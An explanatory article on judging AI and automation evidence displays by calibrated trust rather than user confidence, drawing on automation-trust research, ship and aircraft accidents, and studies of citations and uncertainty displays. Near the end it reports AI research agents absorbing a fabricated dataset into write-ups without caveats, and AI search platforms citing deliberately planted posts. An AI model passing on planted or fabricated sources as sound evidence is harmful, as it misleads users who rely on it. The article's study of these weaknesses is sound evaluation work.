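# Judging evidence displays by calibrated trust rather than by user confidence

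## Evidence displays, trust and the two ways trust can be wrong

A decision aid is any system that gives a person an answer or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them, such as a ship's satellite navigator or an AI search engine. An evidence display is whatever the aid shows beside its answer to help the person decide whether to rely on it, including sources, documents, reasons or a figure for how certain the answer is. One way to judge an evidence display is to ask users how sure they feel after reading it. Research on trust in automation, which goes back to the 1980s, offers a different standard: calibrated trust, or trust that matches the aid's actual reliability.

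### One display and five quantities

Suppose a journalist uses a fact-checking aid to check the claim that a city lost more than a tenth of its population in ten years. The aid returns the verdict "false", a certainty figure of 92% and two documents, a newspaper article and a census table. The journalist reads the article, skips the table and marks the claim as false in a draft. The journalist then estimates an 85% chance that this decision is right. The aid's makers have tested it on 200 similar claims, and 150 of its verdicts were correct. This example contains five quantities that are easy to confuse.

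| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the aid is right, overall or on a given kind of case | 150 verdicts in 200, or 75% |
| System confidence | The probability or verbal certainty that the aid attaches to its own answer | 92% |
| Trust | The user's attitude: the expectation that the aid will help in an uncertain situation | The journalist expects about nine correct verdicts in ten |
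| Reliance | The user's behaviour: acting on the aid's answer | The journalist marks the claim as false |
| User confidence | How sure users say they are, either of the aid's answer or of their own decision | 85% |

System confidence, user confidence and reliability can each change without the others changing. A system confidence of 92% is accurate only if about 92 in every 100 verdicts given that figure are correct, and the overall record of 75% doesn't show whether they are. If the aid added a third document that merely repeated the newspaper article, the journalist's confidence might rise from 85% to 95%, but the aid would still be right on three claims in four.

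A placebo display looks like evidence but carries no information about whether the answer is right. The newspaper article would be one if the aid found equally plausible articles for its wrong verdicts and its right ones. The census table might carry that information. If it records a fall of 11%, the claim is true, and a journalist who reads the table can see that the aid's verdict is wrong. The ability to tell when an aid is right and when it is wrong is called discrimination.

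The journalist over-trusts the aid, expecting nine correct verdicts in ten when it delivers seven or eight. Over-trust leads people to accept wrong answers. Someone who expected only five in ten would under-trust the same aid and reject right answers. Even perfectly calibrated trust is not enough to decide whether to rely on a particular verdict. Appropriate reliance means relying on the aid where doing so gives the better expected result, which also depends on how well the journalist would do alone.

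### Where the idea of calibrated trust came from

Computer-based decision aids spread in the early 1980s, and users were soon trusting them both too much and too little. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes early studies in which users accepted clearly incorrect or irrelevant advice, and accidents in which operators discounted sound information from their control systems. In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines develops, aiming to calibrate users' trust in decision aids. A fuller theory in 1994 applied ideas about trust between people to trust in machines. Tests of that theory on a simulated process plant found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that did not affect the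 plant's overall performance.

The experiments that linked trust to behaviour also used a simulated plant, which pasteurised orange juice. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis supervised by the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, reports four of them. Operators could leave three of the plant's controllers on automatic or take them over by hand, and faults sometimes disturbed the plant. The operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence, meaning their confidence in their own manual control. In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials, so trust at any moment depended partly on earlier events.

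In the second experiment, published in 1994, Lee and Moray studied why operators chose automatic or manual control. Operators generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own skill, and manual control when the reverse was true. In an invented example, an operator who rates their trust in the automatic pump at 7 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 5 will tend to leave the pump on automatic. If their self-confidence were 8, they would tend to use manual control, even with the same trust in the pump.

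Lee fitted a time-series model to these choices, with terms for trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the controllers. Another experiment in the series replicated the result under different faults and linked the individual biases to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. These percentages measure how closely the model fits the choices of people running one simulated plant, not how much reliance would change if a display raised trust by a given amount.

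Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents in a simulation. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. When disturbances impaired their manual control of the plant, very few switched to automatic, and they kept manual control even where it led to catastrophic failure. Such an operator could judge the automation accurately and still be wrong to reject it.

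It is less certain how far this applies to a verdict on a screen. The dissertation *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research on automation that people choose when to use. In that research, trust combined with self-confidence drives the choice, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. When automation is always present, trust, accuracy, task difficulty and prior experience all contribute to people's dependence on it. Most evidence displays accompany an answer that the user has already seen, so they are closer to automation that is always present.

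Parasuraman and Riley gave the behavioural errors their usual names in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can appear as a failure to monitor it or as a biased decision. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. They defined "use" as a person voluntarily switching automation on or off, and "abuse" as designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Misuse and disuse are behaviours that may or may not stem from the attitudes of over-trust and under-trust.

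In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See combined this work with research on trust between people and within organisations. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions are needed, because a journalist who already knows the census figure, or who does not care whether the label is right, has no need to trust the aid.

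Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See defined it as an attitude because behaviour has many causes, and a definition that included behaviour would confuse the effects of trust with those of workload or self-confidence. They used a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. For example, the journalist has heard that the aid did well last year (a belief), expects it to help (trust), plans to follow its verdicts (an intention) and marks the claim as false (reliance). An evidence display acts on the first step by changing what the user believes about the aid.

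Those beliefs draw on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, such as the record of 150 correct verdicts in 200. Process is how the automation works, and the two documents are evidence of it if the aid really derived its verdict from them. Purpose is why the designers built it. A user who read that the aid is meant for claims about public statistics, and not for medical ones, would know when to stop expecting help. Trust can be quite stable when it rests on several of these kinds of information, and volatile when it rests on only one. Stability is welcome only where the trust is well placed, because stable over-trust will be harder to correct than volatile over-trust.

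### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three measures to describe how well trust matches capability. Trust has no natural unit, so the examples below use the percentage of verdicts that a user expects to be correct.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. If the fact-checking aid is right about 75% of claims, a user who expects 75% has calibrated trust, one who expects 90% over-trusts it by 15 points, and one who expects 50% under-trusts it by 25.

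Resolution is how much a user's trust changes with the aid's capability. Suppose an aid is right on 95% of claims about dates, 75% of claims about populations and 55% of claims about causes, and that users ask it about each type equally often. A user who expects 80%, 75% and 70% has an average expectation of 75%, which matches the aid's average accuracy. But the user's expectations span only 10 points, while the aid's accuracy spans 40. This user under-trusts the aid on dates and over-trusts it on causes, and a test that compared only the averages would not reveal either error.

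Specificity concerns whether users trust the right part of the automation at the right moment. Functional specificity is about the parts, which can differ in reliability. The aid may retrieve relevant documents 95% of the time but draw the right verdict from them only 70% of the time. A user who assumes the whole aid is about 85% reliable will trust its retrieval too little and its verdicts too much. A display of well-chosen documents could even encourage this mistake, if users take the quality of the search as a sign that the verdict is right.

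Trust has temporal specificity when it follows changes in the aid's reliability from moment to moment. Suppose the aid has delivered 900 correct verdicts out of 1,000. One afternoon a fault leaves it searching an outdated archive, and only 10 of its next 20 verdicts are correct. Its lifetime record falls only from 90% to 89.2%. A user whose trust follows that record will hardly change their behaviour that afternoon, even though the aid is doing no better than chance, unless the display shows that something has changed.

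### Over-trust: the Royal Majesty

Most of what researchers know about calibration comes from experiments. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies of attempts to calibrate trust and found laboratory and online studies but none in the field. Some researchers have observed people at work, as Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) did with experienced rail signallers in *Understanding is key*, but accidents remain the starkest record of what experienced users do when the stakes are real. With accidents, however, investigators must infer trust from people's actions and testimony.

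The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes how the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver separated about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It signalled the change with one second of chirps and the small letters SOL and DR on a screen in the chart room, away from the officers' main console. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check whether incoming positions were marked invalid, so it kept steering by them. Wind and sea carried the ship 17 nautical miles off its track, and the board found that the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours. On the evening of 10 June, with 1,509 people aboard,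 the ship ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had several pieces of evidence. A map on the radar screen showed the ship following its planned route. Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart, but the coordinates came from the same GPS receiver, so the plot only looked like a check on the electronics. An alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate and would have sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same speed and heading, the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The officers were seeing one faulty source repeated several times. The same thing can happen with two documents shown beside an AI answer if one copies the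 other.

The officers also had independent evidence of their position, but they were, in the board's words, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". A second receiver, using land-based radio signals, had the correct position when the ship grounded, and regularly comparing it with the GPS would have exposed the error. Lookouts reported red lights where none should have been visible, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acted on neither report. He had told the ship's master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, and explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

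The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, and the board thought the officers might have concluded that they did not need a second source. Their trust was not foolish given the system's long-run record, but it lacked temporal specificity, because nothing they attended to showed that this voyage differed from earlier ones. In its finding of probable cause, the board cited over-reliance along with inadequate training, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues.

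### Under-trust: a silenced terrain warning

The harm from under-trust is often financial rather than fatal, and it leaves less evidence. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the controllers' benefit. A more serious case occurred on 9 May 2012, when a Sukhoi Superjet 100 on a demonstration flight for prospective buyers hit Mount Salak in Indonesia. All 45 people aboard died, according to the South China Morning Post's *Human error caused fatal Sukhoi Superjet crash, report says*.

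The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported the findings of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. About 38 seconds before impact, the aircraft's terrain-warning system sounded "terrain ahead, pull up", followed by "avoid terrain" six times. The captain switched the system off, assuming its database was at fault, but the warning was correct. The committee's analysis suggested that the crew might still have avoided the mountain up to 24 seconds after the first alert, about 14 seconds before the crash.

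Distraction contributed, as the crew had been deep in a conversation unrelated to the flight and the captain had let the aircraft stray out of its planned orbit. But he switched off the warning because he believed the aid was unreliable, which was false at that moment. He distrusted one specific component, the stored terrain data, but he was still mistaken. A display that let a pilot tell a database error from a real mountain within a few seconds would have addressed that doubt directly, whereas a louder alarm would not.

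### Why trust guides reliance without fixing it

A silenced alarm is weak evidence of distrust unless we know why it was silenced. In January 1987 a set of freight locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. On the leading locomotive, someone had muted the whistle that alerts the crew to restrictive signals. Mehrotra and colleagues include a Baltimore train accident, apparently this one, among those to which under-trust contributed. The NTSB's *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, The Colonial* (1988) offers little support for that reading. It lists the muted whistle as a contributing factor, but the probable cause it gives is the engineer's impairment from marijuana together with the failure to require and use automatic backup devices.

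Circumstances can also keep people from acting on their trust. Lee and See observe that an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Parasuraman and Riley add mental workload and risk, and warn that automation use is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ widely. If the journalist has one minute until deadline, they can't read a document that takes four minutes. They have to either include the verdict unchecked or leave it out, however much they trust the aid.

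Accountability can lower or raise a person's reliance on an aid without changing their trust in it. A journalist who will have to answer for a wrong label may check the census table even though they trust the aid. If the newsroom requires a written reason for every departure from the aid's verdict, a journalist may follow the verdict despite doubting it.

Trust affects how closely people watch an aid as well as whether they act on its output. In the last of Lee's four experiments, operators monitored untrusted automation more often, which gave them more chances to notice what it was doing. High trust tends to make people monitor less, and on the Royal Majesty it meant that nobody compared the two receivers, although both were available.

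A display can therefore help calibrate users' trust without changing their behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an early example, presented by Bauhs and Cooke in 1994. Information about an expert system, a program meant to give specialist advice, helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

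## Choosing the target: why more confidence is not the goal

Anyone who evaluates an evidence display must first decide what counts as success. Greater user confidence should not be the goal, because people can become surer of an aid's answers without getting any better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Confidence is still the easiest candidate to measure, since an evaluator can show two versions of a display to two groups, ask how sure each group feels, and keep the version with the higher score.

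### What a display adds to decisions

An aid's answer is already right or wrong when the display appears beside it, so the display improves decisions mainly by changing which answers people accept. It helps when someone accepts a right answer they would otherwise have rejected, or rejects a wrong one they would otherwise have accepted. It does harm when it has the opposite effect.

If a display raises people's confidence in right and wrong answers equally, they will accept more of both. The display does not help them tell which answers to accept, so its effect on their decisions depends entirely on how the aid's reliability compares with their own.

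In an invented example, users ask an aid 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and the aid is right 80% of the time. Users who reject its answer work the question out alone and are right half the time, whether or not the aid was right. With no display, users accept 70 of the aid's answers, of which 56 are right and 14 are wrong. They get 15 of the other 30 right on their own, for a total of 71 correct decisions.

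If a placebo display lifts acceptance to 90% of right and wrong answers alike, users of an aid that is right 80% of the time accept 72 right answers and get 5 of the remaining 10 right, so their total rises to 77. If the aid is right only 40% of the time, the same display lowers the total from 43 to 41. With an informative display, users accept 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. When the aid is right 80% of the time, they accept 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones and get 11 of the remaining 22 right, for a total of 83.

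| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions per 100, aid right 80% of the time | Correct decisions per 100, aid right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 71 | 43 |
| Placebo | 90% | 90% | 77 | 41 |
| Informative | 90% | 30% | 83 | 59 |

A short formula covers the first two rows. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *h* the user's success rate when working alone, and *a* the share of answers that the user accepts, right and wrong alike. The share of correct decisions is:

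*ar* + (1 − *a*)*h* = *h* + *a*(*r* − *h*)

Every extra ten points of acceptance changes the number of correct decisions per 100 by 10(*r* − *h*), which is three more with the better aid and one fewer with the worse aid. If the aid and the user are equally accurate, extra acceptance makes no difference.

The formula also implies that uniform reassurance can raise users of the better aid to at most 80 correct decisions. They make 80 if they accept every answer, the same number the aid would get right without them. With the informative display, they make 83 because they catch some of the aid's errors and correct half of those. If they could recognise every error, they would make 90.

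A confidence survey could easily rank the two displays in the wrong order. With the better aid, users accept 90 of every 100 answers when they see the placebo display and 78 when they see the informative one. If their stated confidence follows their acceptance, the placebo display will score higher on the survey even though users make worse decisions with it.

The example leaves out that a document can supply the right answer as well as expose a wrong one, as the census table does for the journalist checking the population claim. If the example included this, users who rejected the aid's answer would be right more than half the time, and the informative display would have a larger advantage.

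### Trust is worth having where it is deserved

In her 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill makes a parallel argument about trust in people and institutions. She responds to the common complaint that trust has declined and that society needs more of it by saying, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She aims instead to trust the trustworthy and to refuse trust to everyone else. She points out that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust.

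O'Neill sees trust as a response to trustworthiness, which she thinks people need to judge by asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular respect. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. A poll on whether people trust teachers misses that distinction. A survey on whether people trust a fact-checking aid would miss a similar distinction if the aid were good on dates but poor on causes.

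Such surveys do have a use. O'Neill observes in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* that information about attitudes helps those who want to influence the people who hold them, which is why political parties and advertisers like polls. It offers little to someone trying to place trust well. A company that sells a decision aid may have good commercial reasons to know how confident its customers feel, but that knowledge does little to help a hospital decide whether its doctors should use the aid.

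O'Neill was writing about people and institutions, so the argument needs some adjustment before it applies to machines. Honesty, for instance, applies to the aid's makers, who choose what the display shows, while competence and reliability apply to the aid itself. The core of the argument holds no matter who or what is trusted. Misplaced trust does harm, and a measure that counts it as a success will hide that harm.

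In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her earlier lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry. People need to trace a claim to a particular source and check that source. Reading extra copies of the same newspaper or citing a favourite website adds nothing. If she is right, a list of sources gives people no reason to trust an answer unless they can use it to check the answer.

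### When confidence rises and accuracy does not

The argument so far matters because confidence and accuracy do not reliably rise together. Oskamp's *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965) is a well-known early demonstration, and it involved no machine. Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a real man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and estimated how likely they were to be right. Between the first and last instalments, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

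Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%. The judges were about 7 points overconfident at the start and about 25 points at the end. Oskamp used a single case, and the low scores suggest that the case history may have contained little that could help answer the questions. That limits what we can conclude from the study about clinicians in general, but it makes the case history more like a placebo display.

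In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with an AI aid. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and paid them for correct answers. The students first chose an answer alone and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could revise both. Finally, they saw either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image regions that had most influenced the AI, and could revise again.

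| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points but left confidence about the same. Adding the explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy. An evaluator who measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanation helped and the answer didn't.

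Cohen and colleagues also compared the puzzles that the AI got right with those it got wrong. Where the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. Where it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change too small to mean much. These results don't suggest that the explanations helped students tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but the sample was small and could have missed a modest benefit. Confidence rose by only a fifth of a point.

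The same researchers found a case where explanations improved accuracy. They gave 80 students ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, alongside answers from an AI that was right on six of them. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Students who also saw the AI's written explanations got 72.5% right, above the AI's own 60%.

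The explanations acted like the informative display in the worked example. Students who saw them accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% for students who saw only the answer, and replaced 47.5% of its wrong answers with right ones, compared with 27.5%. On 100 such questions, students who saw explanations would get about 53.5 right by following the AI and another 19 by correcting it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal argument better than a pattern of shapes, but the two experiments also used different AI models.

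Subjective ratings were a poor guide to this success. Average trust was 4.45 out of 5 among students who saw the AI's explanations and 4.00 among those who saw its probability for each possible answer. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays, although the group shown probabilities got only 47.0% of the questions right, more than 25 points below the group shown explanations. An evaluator with only the trust ratings would have had little reason to prefer the explanations.

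Steyvers and colleagues found that longer AI explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers.

### Citations that nobody checks

Researchers can use citations to test directly whether a display can raise trust while carrying no information. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. For some participants the addresses came from a web search for pages relevant to the answer. For others the researchers drew them at random from citations for earlier participants' questions.

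Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that controlled for age, education and similar factors, a citation added 0.39 points to trust, but a random one added 0.27 points less. Trust was therefore still about 0.13 points higher with a random citation than with none.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random. But the estimated gain is small for a ten-point scale, and they report no separate test of whether it differs from zero. Their regression also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

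Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and checking meant just moving the mouse over it, which showed its address. The apparent gain in trust from random citations was absent where participants had checked them. Average trust in those answers was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

That pattern fits a placebo that stops working when people inspect it, but another explanation is that people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of low trust. Discovering an irrelevant citation also had little lasting effect, as participants who had checked one rated the chatbot's later answers no lower than before.

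Random and relevant citations looked the same until someone checked them, which people did for fewer than one answer in ten. For those few checks to lower average trust by 0.27 points, each would have had to lower trust by nearly three points, far more than the ratings show. Part of the gap between random and relevant citations may therefore reflect differences between the people who saw each kind.

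*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults. Participants read answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. All the answers came from Google's AI-generated search summaries. Participants rated how far they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and Li and Aral combined the five ratings into one measure of trust.

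Adding references to the AI's answers raised trust. Invalid references, whose links were broken or led to sources the AI had made up, raised it as much as valid ones. The size of the effect varied by subject, and the rise was significant for only three of the nine queries: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and policies to fight inflation.

Li and Aral also tested a display meant to help people judge the answers. It used colour to mark how certain the AI was of different passages, with orange for low certainty and green for high. Trust fell when participants saw only orange marks, and fell by less when they saw both colours. Because nobody saw green marks alone, the experiment doesn't show what marking high certainty would do by itself.

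Someone designing a search engine to maximise these trust scores would add references whether or not they worked, and would remove the marks that warned of doubtful passages. Both studies relied on self-reported trust, though Li and Aral also recorded clicks and reading time, and found that people with higher trust in the answers clicked more but spent less time on them. Neither study measured whether a display improved or worsened anyone's decisions. They show that references can raise trust without being sound, but not how often that extra trust leads people to accept errors.

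### The dispute over showing uncertainty

Designers of charts and maps have faced the same choice for years, because almost every estimate they draw has some uncertainty. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation* (Mason, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 survey by Jessica Hullman of people who make visualisations, in which only a quarter of respondents showed uncertainty in at least half of their work. Some did not know how to calculate it, and others said they left it out because it might reduce readers' trust in their conclusions.

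Mason and colleagues criticize the many experiments that score a chart by how much trust or confidence it produces, because such scores penalize any chart that honestly shows uncertainty. One group of map researchers, for example, advised against blending uncertainty into map symbols because it made viewers less confident about the values they read.

On Mason and colleagues' view, that loss of confidence may be what a display should produce. A good display makes a pattern more visible the better the data support it, and hides patterns that noise could have produced. If an apparent difference between two counties is smaller than the measurement error, a reader should find it hard to see.

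Some advocates of showing uncertainty accept trust as the target and argue that openness will increase it. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim with 161 participants. Of these, 82 saw six ordinary maps of the United States, with circles showing quantities such as carbon emissions or binge drinking. The other 79 saw versions in which the circles were fuzzier where the figures were less certain. Participants rated each map on twelve words, including "accurate", "reliable" and "honest".

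Showing uncertainty lowered trust. The odds of a higher trust rating for the fuzzy maps were 0.37 times the odds for the plain ones. A viewer with an even chance of rating a plain map above a given level would have about a 27% chance of doing so with a fuzzy one. Trust fell more for maps dominated by moderate or high uncertainty. Trust in maps dominated by low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in plain maps, so showing uncertainty did not measurably raise trust even when there was little uncertainty to show.

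When readers trust a map less because it shows more uncertainty, a mapmaker who wants their trust has a reason to omit uncertainty whenever it is large, even though readers most need the warning then. If the goal is calibrated trust, this drop is in the right direction. The experiment can't show whether trust fell by the right amount, because Srivastava and colleagues assigned the uncertainty levels artificially and did not ask participants to make decisions with the maps.

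Some results should reassure nervous designers. The fuzzy circles lowered ratings of accuracy much more than ratings of dependability, and they did not significantly change ratings for "honest" and "fair". Readers seemed to doubt the figures without losing trust in the mapmaker. Srivastava and colleagues also cite an experiment by Joslyn and colleagues in which weather maps showing a range of possible outcomes led people to take better precautions without making them less willing to use such forecasts again.

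### The case for raising confidence

People who aim for higher confidence often worry that users won't benefit from an aid they don't use. Li and Aral start from this concern, noting that people who distrust AI-generated content are less likely to use it, whatever its potential benefits. In the worked example, users who reject everything make 50 correct decisions per 100. They would make 71 if they accepted 70% of the answers from an aid that is right 80% of the time.

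But the same reasoning favours distrust when the aid is poor. With an aid that is right 40% of the time, users who reject everything still make 50 correct decisions, compared with 43 if they accept 70% of its answers. With the informative display, users also accept 78 of a good aid's 100 answers, and the display mainly prevents them from using wrong ones.

Li and Aral add that people who distrust an AI system give it less and poorer feedback, which slows its improvement. But the quality of that feedback also depends on what users notice. Users reject two of the better aid's 20 wrong answers when they see the placebo display and 14 when they see the informative one. If developers learn about errors from rejections, they will learn about far more from users who can recognise errors than from users who are merely confident.

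A second argument is that a decision requires someone willing to act on it. A doctor who can see every reason for doubt may order another test instead of starting treatment, and the delay may do harm. The worked example ignores this by assuming that users always decide. Suppose instead that the informative display makes users so hesitant that they leave a random selection of questions undecided. If they left more than about 7% undecided, the informative display's correct decisions would fall from 83 to below the placebo display's 77.

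That is a small margin, so hesitation is worth measuring. Evaluations should record how often people fail to decide and the consequences of the delay, because a general confidence score can't distinguish harmful hesitation from a sensible pause to check. Leaving a question undecided may even be a good outcome if a colleague can easily resolve it.

It also matters whether people are confident in the aid or in themselves. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, when students' answers conflicted with the AI's, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those most confident switched 36% of the time. The researchers did not manipulate confidence, so this is only an association. Still, Lee and Moray found the same pattern in plant operators, and a display that raised self-confidence might reduce use of the aid.

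Raising confidence uniformly is easiest to justify when users trust a good aid too little. In the worked example, the placebo display raises the total from 71 to 77. Users who reject 30% of the answers without being able to tell which are wrong would do better to accept them all. Aiming for calibrated trust already means getting these users to accept more answers, since the aid is right more often than they are. An evaluator can't know that this is the situation without measuring both the aid's reliability and the users' own.

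Even then, a placebo display is a poor remedy. Telling users how often the aid has been right would also raise acceptance of a good aid, and it would give them a reason to stop relying on it if its record got worse. Either method needs testing, because an attempt to correct under-trust can produce too much trust. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who learned why an aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when it did not deserve it.

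A uniform rise is also risky when an aid's reliability varies from one kind of question to another. Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. The placebo display raises the total from 57 correct decisions per 100 to 59, but decisions on the harder half get worse, which the total doesn't show. The informative display raises the total to 71 and improves decisions on both halves.

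## Measuring how reliable the aid and its evidence are

An evaluator can't tell whether users' trust is calibrated without measuring the aid's reliability. If users expect eight right answers in ten, a survey of their trust will give the same result whether the aid gets six right or all ten.

An evaluator needs to measure whether the aid's answer is right, whether the evidence shown with it supports that answer, and whether the source of the evidence is sound. Evidence supports an answer if someone who believed the evidence would have good reason to accept the answer. A source is sound if it is genuine and usually right about facts of the relevant kind.

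### Answer, support and source

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. In the invented cases below, a user asks what percentage of its population a city lost in ten years. The true answer is 11%.

| What fails | Aid's answer | Evidence beside it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 9% | An official estimate of 9%, later corrected by a recount | The national statistics office |
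| Only the support | 11% | A report on the city's housing, with no population figures | The national statistics office |
| Only the source | 11% | A blog post that gives the figure as 11% | A blogger who made the number up and happened to be right |

An accuracy test would catch only the 9% answer. The other two would pass, even though a user who tried to check them would find either no population figure or one they should not believe.

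Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, draw a similar distinction for health information. They ask whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. A sound drug trial in adults might support a statement about dosage but be no use to the parent of a baby. They have not tested their conceptual framework.

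Unsound sources are easy to create. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept and published articles about it through ordinary accounts on websites that AI search platforms often cite. Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms they monitored had cited the articles. An answer that repeated those articles accurately would pass a check of whether its sources support it, because the articles contain the claim. Frequent citation is not a sign of soundness either. The researchers tested 22 publishing platforms linked to commonly cited websites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

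AI research tools have the same weakness. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) found that a single fabricated dataset led AI agents to include false findings in their final write-ups, without any caveat, in 49.56% of runs. Some agents questioned the existing dataset and accepted the fabricated one.

One way to measure soundness is to rate the websites that evidence comes from. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) rated the sources of Google's AI-written search summaries, using credibility scores from 0 to 1 that combine expert and public ratings. The cited sites averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page, though the top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the summaries' sources. About 40% of the summaries' references had no score, and a score for a whole website can't show whether a particular page is unreliable.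 Xu and colleagues also found that source quality was largely independent of whether the sources supported the summaries' claims, so the two need to be measured separately.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 verdicts from a fact-checking aid and finds that 900 are right.

| Kind of claim | Verdicts checked | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 500 | 480 | 96% |
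| Official statistics | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Causes of events | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A journalist who expects 90% accuracy on a claim about causes over-trusts the aid by 30 points. The aid's average accuracy also depends on which kinds of claims people check. If half of a newsroom's claims concerned causes and the rest were split evenly between dates and statistics, the same aid would be right only 76.5% of the time.

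Small groups of verdicts give only rough estimates of accuracy. With 100 verdicts about causes, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, and with 20 the range widens to about 40% to 80%. Evaluators should also choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who divides 1,000 verdicts in enough ways will find a group that did badly by chance. The most useful groups are ones that users can recognise when they see an answer, such as claims about causes.

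Xu and colleagues broke Google's summaries into 98,020 separate claims and checked each one against the pages its summary cited. Those pages supported 89.0% of the claims overall, 94.8% in health and 76.9% in jobs and education. Part of that gap arose because a small subset of the jobs and education searches concerned school closures, and the relevant pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Without such real-time searches, the jobs and education figure rose to 87.7%. An evaluator who finds a low score for one group of cases should read some of them before attributing the score to the aid.

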